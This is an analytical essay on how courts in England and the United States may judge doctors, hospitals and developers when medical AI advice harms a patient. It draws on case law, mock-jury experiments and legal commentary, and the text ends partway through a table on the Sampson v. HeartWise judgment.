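American courts traditionally judge a doctor's conduct against that of other doctors. Tobia and colleagues explain that medical experts testify about customary practice, and often disagree, and jurors decide what a normal physician would have done. Some states now apply a "reasonable physician" test instead, which lets a jury find that a common practice was itself careless. A doctor can usually also defend a choice that only a respectable minority of her profession would make.

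English courts start from *Bolam* (1957), a case about a patient injured during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had given him no muscle relaxant and had not held him down, and the profession disagreed about both precautions. The doctors were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

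Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to a doctor whose AI tool misses a brain tumour. The doctor orders no further tests, and by the time anyone finds the tumour, the harm is irreversible. If the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. Relying on it would be harder to defend if the doctor used it for a purpose it was not designed for, if nobody had tested it on patients like this one, or if her own examination pointed to a tumour. Berz also thinks a doctor may need to order further tests when the tool doesn't explain its answer and a mistake could be fatal.

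NHS Resolution expects the parties in English claims to dispute whether the clinician applied her own judgement, whether she used the tool as her training and its approval required, and whether she ignored its known limitations. In Ella's case, a competent oncologist would probably look for a good reason before ordering five times the usual dose, even if the tool had an impressive record.

### Ella in eight situations

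Price and colleagues predicted how American courts would treat a doctor who gets advice from an AI system. They sort cases by whether the advice is to give standard care, whether it is correct, and whether the doctor accepts it. The table applies this scheme to Ella, assuming one of the two doses helps her and the other harms her.

| Oncology-AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | Ella receives | Result | Doctor probably liable? |
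|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg (standard) | right | accepts | 900 mg | helped | No |
| 900 mg | right | rejects | 4,500 mg | harmed | **Yes** |
| 900 mg | wrong | accepts | 900 mg | harmed | No |
| 900 mg | wrong | rejects | 4,500 mg | helped | No |
| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | right | accepts | 4,500 mg | helped | No |
| 4,500 mg | right | rejects | 900 mg | harmed | No |
| 4,500 mg | wrong | accepts | 4,500 mg | harmed | **Yes** |
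| 4,500 mg | wrong | rejects | 900 mg | helped | No |

The doctor is probably liable only if she gives 4,500 mg and it harms Ella, whether Oncology-AI recommended that dose or advised against it. Price and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, therefore concluded that the "safest" way for a doctor to use medical AI is to confirm what she would have done anyway.

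This gives doctors a reason to ignore the advice that could help patients most. Suppose Oncology-AI recommends 4,500 mg for 100 women and is right about 70 of them. A doctor who follows the AI harms 30 women and may be liable to all 30, while a doctor who gives all 100 the standard dose harms 70 and is probably liable to none.

### How the predictions change as AI becomes usual

The standard of care changes with medical practice. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues' prediction that doctors will probably be able to defend a departure from usual care by showing they relied on AI well before courts hold them liable for rejecting AI advice. The defence requires only that a respectable group of doctors would follow the AI, whereas liability for rejecting its advice requires that hardly any competent doctor would reject it.

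| How Ella came to harm | Few doctors follow the AI | A respectable group does | Nearly all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepted 4,500 mg | Liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Doctor rejected 4,500 mg and gave 900 mg | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable unless she had a good reason |
| Doctor rejected 900 mg and gave 4,500 mg | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Doctor accepted 900 mg | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

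Doctors would have the most freedom in the middle stage, when they could defend giving either dose if the AI recommended the higher one. Courts would have to decide which stage the profession had reached for each tool and task, based mostly on expert evidence about what doctors do, but also on regulatory approval and professional guidelines. Few American physicians use AI to help with diagnosis yet, so most specialties are probably still in the first stage.

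### Are doctors liable whichever way they choose?

Ella's doctor will probably not be liable for giving the standard 900 mg, whatever Oncology-AI recommends. In choosing her dose, the doctor therefore does not yet face the "double bind" of being liable both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice.

Diagnosis is different because a radiologist has no standard answer to rely on. If software flags a possible brain bleed and she sees nothing, English courts would judge her by what a competent radiologist would have done after seeing the flag, because they take a defendant's extra knowledge into account. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed than when both had missed it.

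But besides obeying or ignoring the software, she can look again, ask a colleague or order another scan. If she does what a competent radiologist would do and still concludes that there is no bleed, she has not been negligent, even if she is wrong.

Doctors who fear being sued may order tests mainly to protect themselves. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury research, told Bettelheim that he worries about unnecessary scans, which raise costs and make patients anxious. If nine in ten AI flags are false alarms, a radiologist who orders a second scan after every flag scans nine people without a bleed for each person who has one. That may be worthwhile for brain bleeds, but not for a condition that rarely does harm.

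Doctors still face a weaker form of the double bind, because a patient can sue whether they follow or reject the AI's advice, and even a doctor who wins may spend years defending herself. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products used as intended injure patients. Such a law would give doctors a new reason to accept whatever the software recommends, unless it also protected reasonable overrides.

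### The UK Legal Statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on accidental harm from AI. The Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, was drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and covers only private law. It is guidance and does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. Its general message, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), is that existing English law can deal with these harms without special legislation.

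Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains when clinicians may be liable for harm involving AI. A patient cannot sue an AI system because it has no legal personality. A court will rely on expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done in the same task and situation, and *Bolam* probably remains the main test. A clinician who does not understand a tool well enough, or fails to oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence.

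*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists more specific failings that the Statement discusses for lawyers, including not investigating a system before using it, not testing whether it suits the task, and not addressing its risk of errors and bias. Most of these could apply to doctors too. If Ella's doctor never read a warning in Oncology-AI's instructions that nobody has tested the tool on women with failing kidneys, the doctor will find it hard to argue that she used it with reasonable care.

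If the clinician used an appropriate tool carefully and it was still wrong, she has not breached her duty and Ella's claim against her fails. Ella would then have to consider a claim against the hospital or the developer.

### When not using AI is negligent

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the Statement's example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and reasonably priced. Under *Bolam*, she could still defend herself by showing that responsible radiologists also work without it. Under *Bolitho*, this defence would fail if their reasons were illogical. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999) to show that English courts will examine a failure to use available diagnostic technology, even if the patient's risk of serious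 harm is small.

Berz also quotes Michael Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines that are clearly better at diagnosis. Berz argues that better average accuracy is not enough, and proposes a framework with two stages of transparency.

Before adopting an AI tool, doctors need to know what it is for, where its training data came from and where it performs badly. Its use must also be lawful, which requires regulatory approval and informed consent, and a body such as NICE must have endorsed it. If these conditions are all met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool should have to explain why. She could say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that the patient was too different from those it was designed for, but general unease would not be enough.

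Once the tool is in use, each recommendation must come with enough information for the doctor to understand it in clinical terms. A score alone, such as "malignancy risk: 0.72", is not enough. The screen might also show the size and growth rate of the lesion, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. A doctor might have a duty to follow the recommendation only if she has enough information to understand it, and she could still reject it for a good clinical reason.

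Oncology-AI has regulatory approval, but if no body like NICE has endorsed it, Ella's doctor would have no duty under this framework to use it or follow its advice.

Berz gives several reasons for not relying on statistical superiority alone. Accuracy figures from a developer's tests may not hold for another hospital's patients. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor using it. A tool can also make fewer errors overall but more among a minority of patients. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of 1,000 patients, with the same error rate for the 100 who belong to an ethnic minority. An AI system misdiagnoses 5% of the other 900 but 25% of the minority. Total errors fall from 100 to 70, but errors among minority patients rise from 10 to 25.

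The point about minorities is the strongest, because a doctor who knows of this difference has a good reason not to use the tool for those patients. The comparison with a particular doctor is less convincing as an argument about breach. An unusually skilled doctor might have less need of the tool, but a less skilled doctor could not use her own limitations as an excuse, because English courts hold all doctors to the standard of a competent one.

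The requirement for explanations is also debatable. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain, and in experiments, plausible explanations and citations sometimes persuaded doctors to accept wrong AI answers. Berz replies that drugs must meet clear standards of safety and effectiveness, while standards for AI are less developed. If that is the main difference, good trials that report results for each patient group might be a better basis for a duty than an explanation of each answer.

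### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A careless doctor is liable only for harm that her carelessness caused. Suppose a radiologist and her AI software both miss a lung tumour. If a competent radiologist would have seen it, she breached her duty even though the software missed it too. The patient must then show that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better outcome. The software's miss is some evidence that the tumour was hard to see, but software and people often miss different things.

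The result is different if the patient's only complaint is that the radiologist never switched the software on. If the software would also have missed the tumour, the claim fails because using it would have changed nothing.

Suppose the software flagged the tumour, but the radiologist carelessly failed to open its report and says she would have dismissed the flag anyway. In *Bolitho*, a doctor who did not come to see a child struggling to breathe similarly said that she would not have put in a breathing tube even if she had come. The claim failed because the court accepted this and also decided that leaving the tube out would not have been negligent. The radiologist could likewise succeed only if a responsible radiologist might also have dismissed the flag, since she can't avoid liability by saying that she would have made a second careless mistake.

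Ella's claim could fail for the same reason. If her doctor approved 4,500 mg without checking it, but a competent oncologist would have approved it after a careful check, the failure to check did not cause the harm.

Statistics may not be enough to prove what would have happened if a doctor had used AI. Berz discusses *XYZ v Schering*, in which an English court considered whether showing that a drug had doubled a risk could prove causation. Applied to AI, this would mean that working without a tool must at least double the risk of an error. Suppose radiologists miss 10 of every 100 tumours without AI and 4 with it, and the AI causes no new misses. It would have prevented six of the ten misses, so it would probably have prevented any particular one. If they still miss 6 with AI, it would have prevented only four of the ten. The tool is clearly useful, but no patient could show from these figures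 alone that it would probably have prevented her tumour from being missed.

Running the same version of the software on the original scan would be better. Mandagere notes that, according to the Statement, experts can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence by experiment. Such a test may be impossible if the developer has replaced that version or the system gives different answers to the same question.

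Mandagere describes two other routes in the Statement. If the harm would not have happened without the combined carelessness of several parties, a patient may be able to claim against one that materially contributed to it. A court might also accept proof that a defendant materially increased the risk, as the House of Lords did in *Fairchild*, a case about workers exposed to asbestos by several employers. The Statement suggests that the opacity of AI might justify a similar approach, but Berz points out that the Supreme Court treats *Fairchild* as a narrow exception. Berz's caution seems right for many AI claims, because better logs or tests could often provide evidence that was beyond medical science in the asbestos cases.

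### Cases so far

Courts have provided little guidance. The Statement notes that negligence law does not yet appear to have been applied to AI failures, as the Law Gazette reported. NHS Resolution's guidance, updated in September 2026, says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. American experts told Bettelheim in November that the United States also had few established precedents.

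Some lawsuits have involved older or simpler software. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That result doesn't settle when a doctor is negligent for following such a tool's advice.

Many malpractice claims settle, so even when patients sue over newer AI systems, a court may never explain what the doctor should have done.

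### What a useful record contains

With so few precedents, a doctor's best protection may be a clear record of her reasoning. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), the health lawyer Dan Silverboard advises doctors to note whether they used AI, whether they followed its recommendation and why. Clyde & Co adds that a doctor who consults a chatbot should record her prompt and how she applied the answer to the patient. The table gives examples for Ella.

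| What to record | Doctor accepts 4,500 mg | Doctor rejects it and gives 900 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version and advice | Oncology-AI 3.2 recommended 4,500 mg | Oncology-AI 3.2 recommended 4,500 mg |
| Data it used | Weight and kidney results from that morning | A kidney result from six weeks earlier |
| Her view beforehand | She had planned 900 mg | She had planned 900 mg |
| Her reason | The tumour had resisted 900 mg, and a trial supports the higher dose | A new result shows that Ella's kidneys are failing |
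| Other checks | A second oncologist and the pharmacist agreed | The pharmacist confirmed the new result |
| What she told Ella | The dose is five times the usual one, and software suggested it | The software suggested more, but her kidneys make that unsafe |
| Next step | Blood test in three days | Scan after the second cycle |

The hospital's system can automatically store the tool's version, the data, the recommendation and the time, so the doctor only has to write her reasons. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tools and versions were in use and when. The note "AI reviewed, agree" shows little more than that she clicked a button. A reason she wrote before Ella fell ill is more convincing than one she gives two years later, though it can hurt her defence if it shows that she saw a warning and had no good answer to it.

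Hospitals should not require doctors to give reasons only when they override the AI, since this makes accepting its advice the easier choice. They could instead require a short note whenever the doctor departs from either usual care or the AI's recommendation. Ella's doctor would then have to explain a 4,500 mg dose even if Oncology-AI had recommended it.

Missing records can also affect a claim. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not measured noise levels when it should have, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw a conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. If Ella's hospital had a duty to keep Oncology-AI's logs and deleted them, a court might be more willing to accept her account of what the doctor saw.

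## How jurors and medical experts judge doctors who used AI

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have studied how the people who decide malpractice claims would respond to such a case. In the United States, these people are usually jurors without medical training. In Germany, judges decide, but they rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed medical expert.

### Two experiments with Ella's doctor

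Tobia and colleagues presented Ella's case to Americans in March 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023. They also repeated it in 2023 and 2024 with physicians at four German academic hospitals, who stood in for court-appointed experts.

Each participant read one of the four versions of the story and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

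Tobia and colleagues had set out four models of how people might judge the doctor.

| Model | What counts in the doctor's favour | Ratings it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow AI | She did what the AI recommended | Higher whenever she accepts |
| Follow standard care | She gave the standard dose | Higher whenever Ella gets the standard dose |
| Follow both | Each of these | Highest for accepting standard advice, lowest for rejecting it |
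| Discretionary | Neither matters much | Similar in all four versions |

These were the average ratings:

| Participants | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Non-standard advice accepted | Non-standard advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
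| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

The published article gives the German physicians' rating for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07, which is evidently a misprint because the scale has only seven points. The article's other statistics imply a rating of about 6.07.

The American ratings best fit a "follow both" rule, in which doctors are judged more favorably for following the AI and for giving the standard dose. In 2023, Americans rated the doctor 0.71 points lower for rejecting standard AI advice than for accepting it. When the advice was non-standard, the gap was 0.13 points and could be due to chance. Averaging the ratings in pairs gives an effect of about 0.4 points for following the AI and about 0.3 for giving the standard dose.

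This pattern could also arise if some people cared only about the AI and others only about standard care. Tobia and colleagues checked for this in 2020 and found one cluster of ratings rather than the two that such a split would have produced, and 77% of participants rated both factors as at least moderately important.

The German physicians judged doctors about 0.5 points more favourably for following the AI and about 0.2 points more favourably for giving the standard dose, though the second difference could be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues still favour "follow both" for this group, but "follow AI" fits about as well, and 248 people are too few to tell the two apart. On average, the physicians were 0.67 points more lenient than American adults.

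When the AI recommended 4,500 mg, participants rated a doctor who gave that dose and one who gave the standard 900 mg about equally. Price and colleagues had instead predicted from the law that only giving 4,500 mg would expose the doctor to liability. An oncologist therefore can't count on the standard dose to protect her from a jury as well as it should in theory.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues call their study a successful replication, but it reproduced only the pattern of the earlier results, not their size. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the slightly different wording may have mattered. Either way, the later figure is safer to rely on.

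### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a different mistake, in which a radiologist overlooks something on a scan. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes their experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. Bernstein's team asked 1,334 American adults only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care to the patient. Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff, who was the patient or the patient's family.

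Researchers had 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed lung cancer, randomly assigning the people in each group to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
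| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI found an abnormality that the radiologist had missed, the share of jurors who sided against her was 17 percentage points higher in the first case and 14 points higher in the second than when she used no AI. When the AI missed it too, using AI did not clearly help her, since the differences of 6 and 2 points could be due to chance.

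This seems hard on radiologists, because an AI's false all-clear can lead them to miss an abnormality. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an earlier pilot study, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, but 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported none.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains the "AI penalty" by saying that people often think AI is "magic" and gets everything right, so a radiologist who contradicts it looks careless.

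### Error rates as courtroom evidence

Telling participants how often the AI errs helped the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed case. When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided against her fell from 72.9% to 48.8% once they knew that half of its flags were false alarms. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share fell from 50% to 34% once they knew that it rarely misses anything, perhaps because this bleed seemed unusually hard to see. The shares also fell in the lung cancer case, but by only 6 or 7 points, which could be chance in groups of roughly 136 people.

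A defence lawyer would therefore want to present these numbers, but they do not clearly favour the defence. If half of the AI's flags are false alarms, the patient's lawyer could point out that the radiologist dismissed a warning with an even chance of being right, just before the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse.

The false-alarm figure also depends on how many of the patients scanned have a bleed. Suppose the software catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, it produces 45 correct flags and about 48 false ones, so about half are false. If 200 of the 1,000 have a bleed, there are 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 18% are false.

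The figure for missed abnormalities can mislead even more. If 10 in 1,000 patients have a bleed, software that never flags anything misses every bleed but is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears. A court should therefore ask how the AI performed on similar patients at the same hospital, which the hospital can answer only if it has been tracking the AI's results.

### Reading the scan twice

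Bernstein and colleagues again used a brain bleed in a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*. In their scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleed and causes irreversible brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when she read it twice. The second figure is close to the earlier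 result for a radiologist who used no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

In the two-read version, the radiologist looked twice and formed an opinion before the AI could influence her. The study can't show which of these differences impressed participants. If it was the early opinion, Ella's oncologist might get similar credit for writing down her planned dose before opening Oncology-AI, though nobody has tested this. AJMC also points out that a double read may not help when the AI misses the abnormality too.

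A second read takes time, and its effect on jurors doesn't show whether it catches more bleeds. A hospital could introduce second reads mainly to make a better impression in court.

### Reconciling the two lines of research

Tacconelli and colleagues concluded that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability, while Bernstein's group found that AI can increase it. These conclusions are compatible because participants in both lines of research judged rejecting correct AI advice more harshly than sharing the AI's error. A doctor who overrides Oncology-AI in Ella's story is always rejecting good advice, and the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag made the same kind of mistake.

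The experiments with Ella had no version without AI, so they can't show whether the doctor gained by accepting the advice or lost by rejecting it. Bernstein's experiment included one, and it suggests that most of the difference is a penalty for rejecting correct advice, at least for missed diagnoses.

The effects are also similar in size. One group of researchers collected ratings and the other collected yes-or-no answers, but a standard statistical conversion puts both on one scale. In the 2023 American sample, rejecting standard advice rather than accepting it lowered the rating by about 0.44 standard deviations. The equivalent figures for a radiologist who contradicted the AI rather than agreeing with it are about 0.55 for the brain bleed and 0.42 for the cancer.

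The results differ for non-standard advice. Ella's doctor could reject a recommendation of 4,500 mg and be judged little or no more harshly for it, probably because she could point to the usual dose. A radiologist who misses a bleed can't make a similar defense, because missing a bleed isn't usual practice.

Hindsight probably affects these judgments too. A bleed on a scan looks obvious once someone points to it, whereas oncologists can still disagree about a dose after the patient has been harmed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade lay jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality they can see themselves.

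None of these experiments covered a doctor who follows a false alarm and harms a patient with unnecessary treatment. If jurors judged that doctor just as harshly, the advice to doctors would be quite different.

### How far mock verdicts can be trusted

Participants read a short story and heard no opposing experts, whereas a real jury may hear days of evidence. In a trial over Ella's treatment, one expert would defend reliance on Oncology-AI and another would attack it. Tobia and colleagues raise the possibility that jurors generally defer to the expert who favours AI.

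Participants also did not deliberate, and deliberation could widen the differences. If 75% of potential jurors side against the radiologist, about 94% of randomly drawn 12-person juries would start with a majority against her. If 53% do, about 47% of juries would. If juries usually decide the way most of their members first leaned, a second read would matter far more than the 22-point gap suggests. But a few jurors who understand error rates might persuade the others.

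The patient was harmed in every version, so the results show how doctors are judged after harm occurs, not which choice is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. An oncologist who is confident that the AI's advice would injure Ella should reject it, whatever jurors think of overrides.

Many participants also failed attention checks or didn't finish. Tacconelli and colleagues analysed only 1,202 of the 2,291 Americans who took part. In the 2020 experiment, more people remained in the versions where the doctor accepted the advice (761) than in those where she rejected it (595), which could have skewed the comparison. Tobia and colleagues got similar results when they included everyone, and real juries also include inattentive people.

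The German physicians may know less about the relevant specialty and about giving evidence than court-appointed experts would. All the answers about Ella date from 2024 or earlier, and opinions of AI may have changed since. I trust the direction of these findings more than the percentages, and neither predicts the outcome of a particular trial.

### Why blame settles on the doctor

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued that AI worsens people's existing tendency to credit doctors with extraordinary mental and moral abilities and then hold them to unrealistic standards. Patil calls this view of doctors "superhumanization" in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*. Hospitals now expect doctors to use AI to avoid mistakes and to recognize when it is wrong, although doctors did not choose the software and can't see how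 it works. When something goes wrong, doctors face blame whether they followed the AI or ignored it.

An article described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) cites research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than healthcare organisations, AI vendors or regulators. It recommends that hospitals give doctors checklists for evaluating AI output, track which uses of AI work well, and let doctors practise in simulations.

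It is less certain that this pressure will cause burnout and further errors. Patil says this claim extrapolates from research on anxiety and second-guessing in other kinds of work. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 study protocol, summarises surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often pointed to developers and institutions.

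An experiment outside medicine suggests one way doctors could come to be blamed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for hypothetical incidents such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault, so participants had to divide the AI's share among the company that supplied the system, the person who used it and the victim.

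In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user or the victim instead of going entirely to the company. Part of this shift occurs because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 26 of 95 judgements. In a hospital, the user would be the doctor and the victim Ella. Jurors may be less likely to blame a patient who never touched the software, which would leave more of the blame for her doctor.

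### How fear of liability changes care

Doctors who fear lawsuits may practise defensive medicine by ordering extra tests, spending longer explaining risks, refusing certain work or referring patients elsewhere. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) cites a survey published in 2010 in which 78% of American physicians strongly agreed that relying on clinical judgement instead of tests was becoming riskier. It also cites evidence that doctors misjudge their legal risk and that changes in the law do little to alter how they see it.

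Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians, most of them still in training. Each imagined choosing a patient's drug dose at a large hospital, using a mock-up of a patient record that included an AI recommendation. All ten worried that doctors would accept such recommendations without thinking. Some already protected themselves by following hospital guidelines or consulting a specialist and documenting that they had, but they weren't sure how to document a decision about AI advice. One feared that if she wrote a note explaining why she had rejected the advice, a lawyer would use it to test how well she knew the guidelines.

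Most of the physicians said they would completely disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to extra liability. One thought a doctor could ignore bad suggestions with "no harm no foul". The mock-jury results suggest that this strategy could backfire. It protects a doctor who is right, but participants judged doctors most harshly when they rejected correct AI advice and the patient was harmed. Ten interviews are too few to show how common the attitude is, and doctors may not treat a real system the way they say they would treat an imaginary one.

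Mansi and Riedl recommend showing the AI's advice alongside the guidelines and sources that doctors already trust, and telling doctors how a court might use their notes. This would help with doctors' fear of not knowing how their decisions will be judged, but they would still have an incentive to agree with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that radiologists who disagree with an AI and turn out to be wrong will have that used against them, which discourages them from disagreeing.

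Developers can also act defensively to avoid liability. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits at a Chinese hospital, in which randomly selected patients were given access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to most of its mentions of medication, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a company risks more by suggesting a harmful drug than an unnecessary test.

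Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but among everyone offered it, the share of visits that included a test rose by 2.7 percentage points from 23%, while the share that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 points from 87%. Testing increased even though the doctors had no AI to follow or override. The experiment can't establish the developers' motive or whether the extra tests were worthwhile.

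## Claims against hospitals and developers, and who finally pays

If Ella's doctor used Oncology-AI with reasonable care, Ella has no negligence claim against the doctor and can recover damages only from the hospital or the developer. If the doctor was careless, the hospital and developer may still share the blame, and they can usually pay more than an individual doctor can.

### The hospital

An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work, a rule called vicarious liability. If the hospital employs Ella's doctor and Ella proves the doctor was negligent, the hospital must pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many American doctors are independent contractors, and hospitals generally aren't liable for these doctors' mistakes. Courts often make an exception if the hospital led the patient to believe the doctor worked for it.

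Hospitals also have their own duties. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) lists validating AI tools, training staff, arranging consent and auditing results. Suppose Ella's hospital learned in March that Oncology-AI recommends doses that are too high for women with poor kidney function, but told nobody and left it running. In June, Ella's doctor accepted a dose that would have looked reasonable to any oncologist who didn't know about the fault. The doctor probably wasn't negligent, so vicarious liability doesn't help Ella, but she has a strong claim against the hospital for its own carelessness.

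The hospital's own duties matter most when software replaces a human check. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a sepsis tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. Before the hospital adopted it, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift. If a patient's predicted risk stays at 24% while he gets sicker, no alert appears and the nurse has nothing to override. His family's lawyer would ask who chose the 25% threshold and on what evidence, and whether the hospital told nurses to stop screening.

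A claim about software maintenance may not count as malpractice. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that a hospital had failed to update a surgical microscope's software. They could sue for ordinary negligence because the software handled administrative functions. This can help patients, because in malpractice cases many states set shorter deadlines, limit damages or require an expert's statement at the outset.

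In England, an NHS trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, so it stays responsible for their care even if it gives the work to someone else. According to Clyde & Co, a trust that uses AI diagnostic tools keeps this duty and is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The patient must still show that someone failed to take reasonable care, so a wrong AI answer alone does not make the trust liable. A trust that pays can try to recover the money from the developer, either under their contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one liable party claim a share from another.

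### Software injuries in American courts

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 American court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Some of these decisions were outside healthcare. The medical cases fell into three groups.

| What happened | Example | Whom patients sue |
|---|---|---|
| Software for managing care was defective | *Lowe v. Cerner*: a confusing interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't | Developer, hospital |
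| A clinician relied on software for a decision | *Sampson v. HeartWise*: screening software reported a young man's heart scan as normal | Developer, doctor |
| Software in a device malfunctioned, or someone set it up wrongly | *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates*: an error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine | Doctor, hospital, device maker |

Plaintiffs struggled when they couldn't identify a specific defect in the software's design. They had to show how and why an error occurred, not only that it did. Ella would therefore need to prove more than that Oncology-AI recommended 4,500 mg and that this dose harmed her. She would have a much better claim if she could prove that the tool treats a missing kidney result as normal.

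Mello and Guha also found that claims against doctors are harder to prove because software works better for some groups of patients than for others. A doctor may know that a tool is accurate overall but have no reason to distrust it for a particular patient. Courts also did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a simple scheduling program could affect a later claim about a neural network.

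These decisions are a small and unusual sample, since most claims settle without a decision and few of the 51 involved AI. The full article, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, calls the signals from case law "somewhat faint".

### The HeartWise judgment

In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Alabama to find out whether he had inherited his father's fatal heart defect. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise, which had developed the screening programme. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report described his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother said that a nurse practitioner then told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of an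 inherited heart condition.

The Alabama Supreme Court reached a different result on each claim by Sampson's widow, according to the full judgment in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. Bettelheim's report that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors is therefore only partly right.

| Claim | Result in 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
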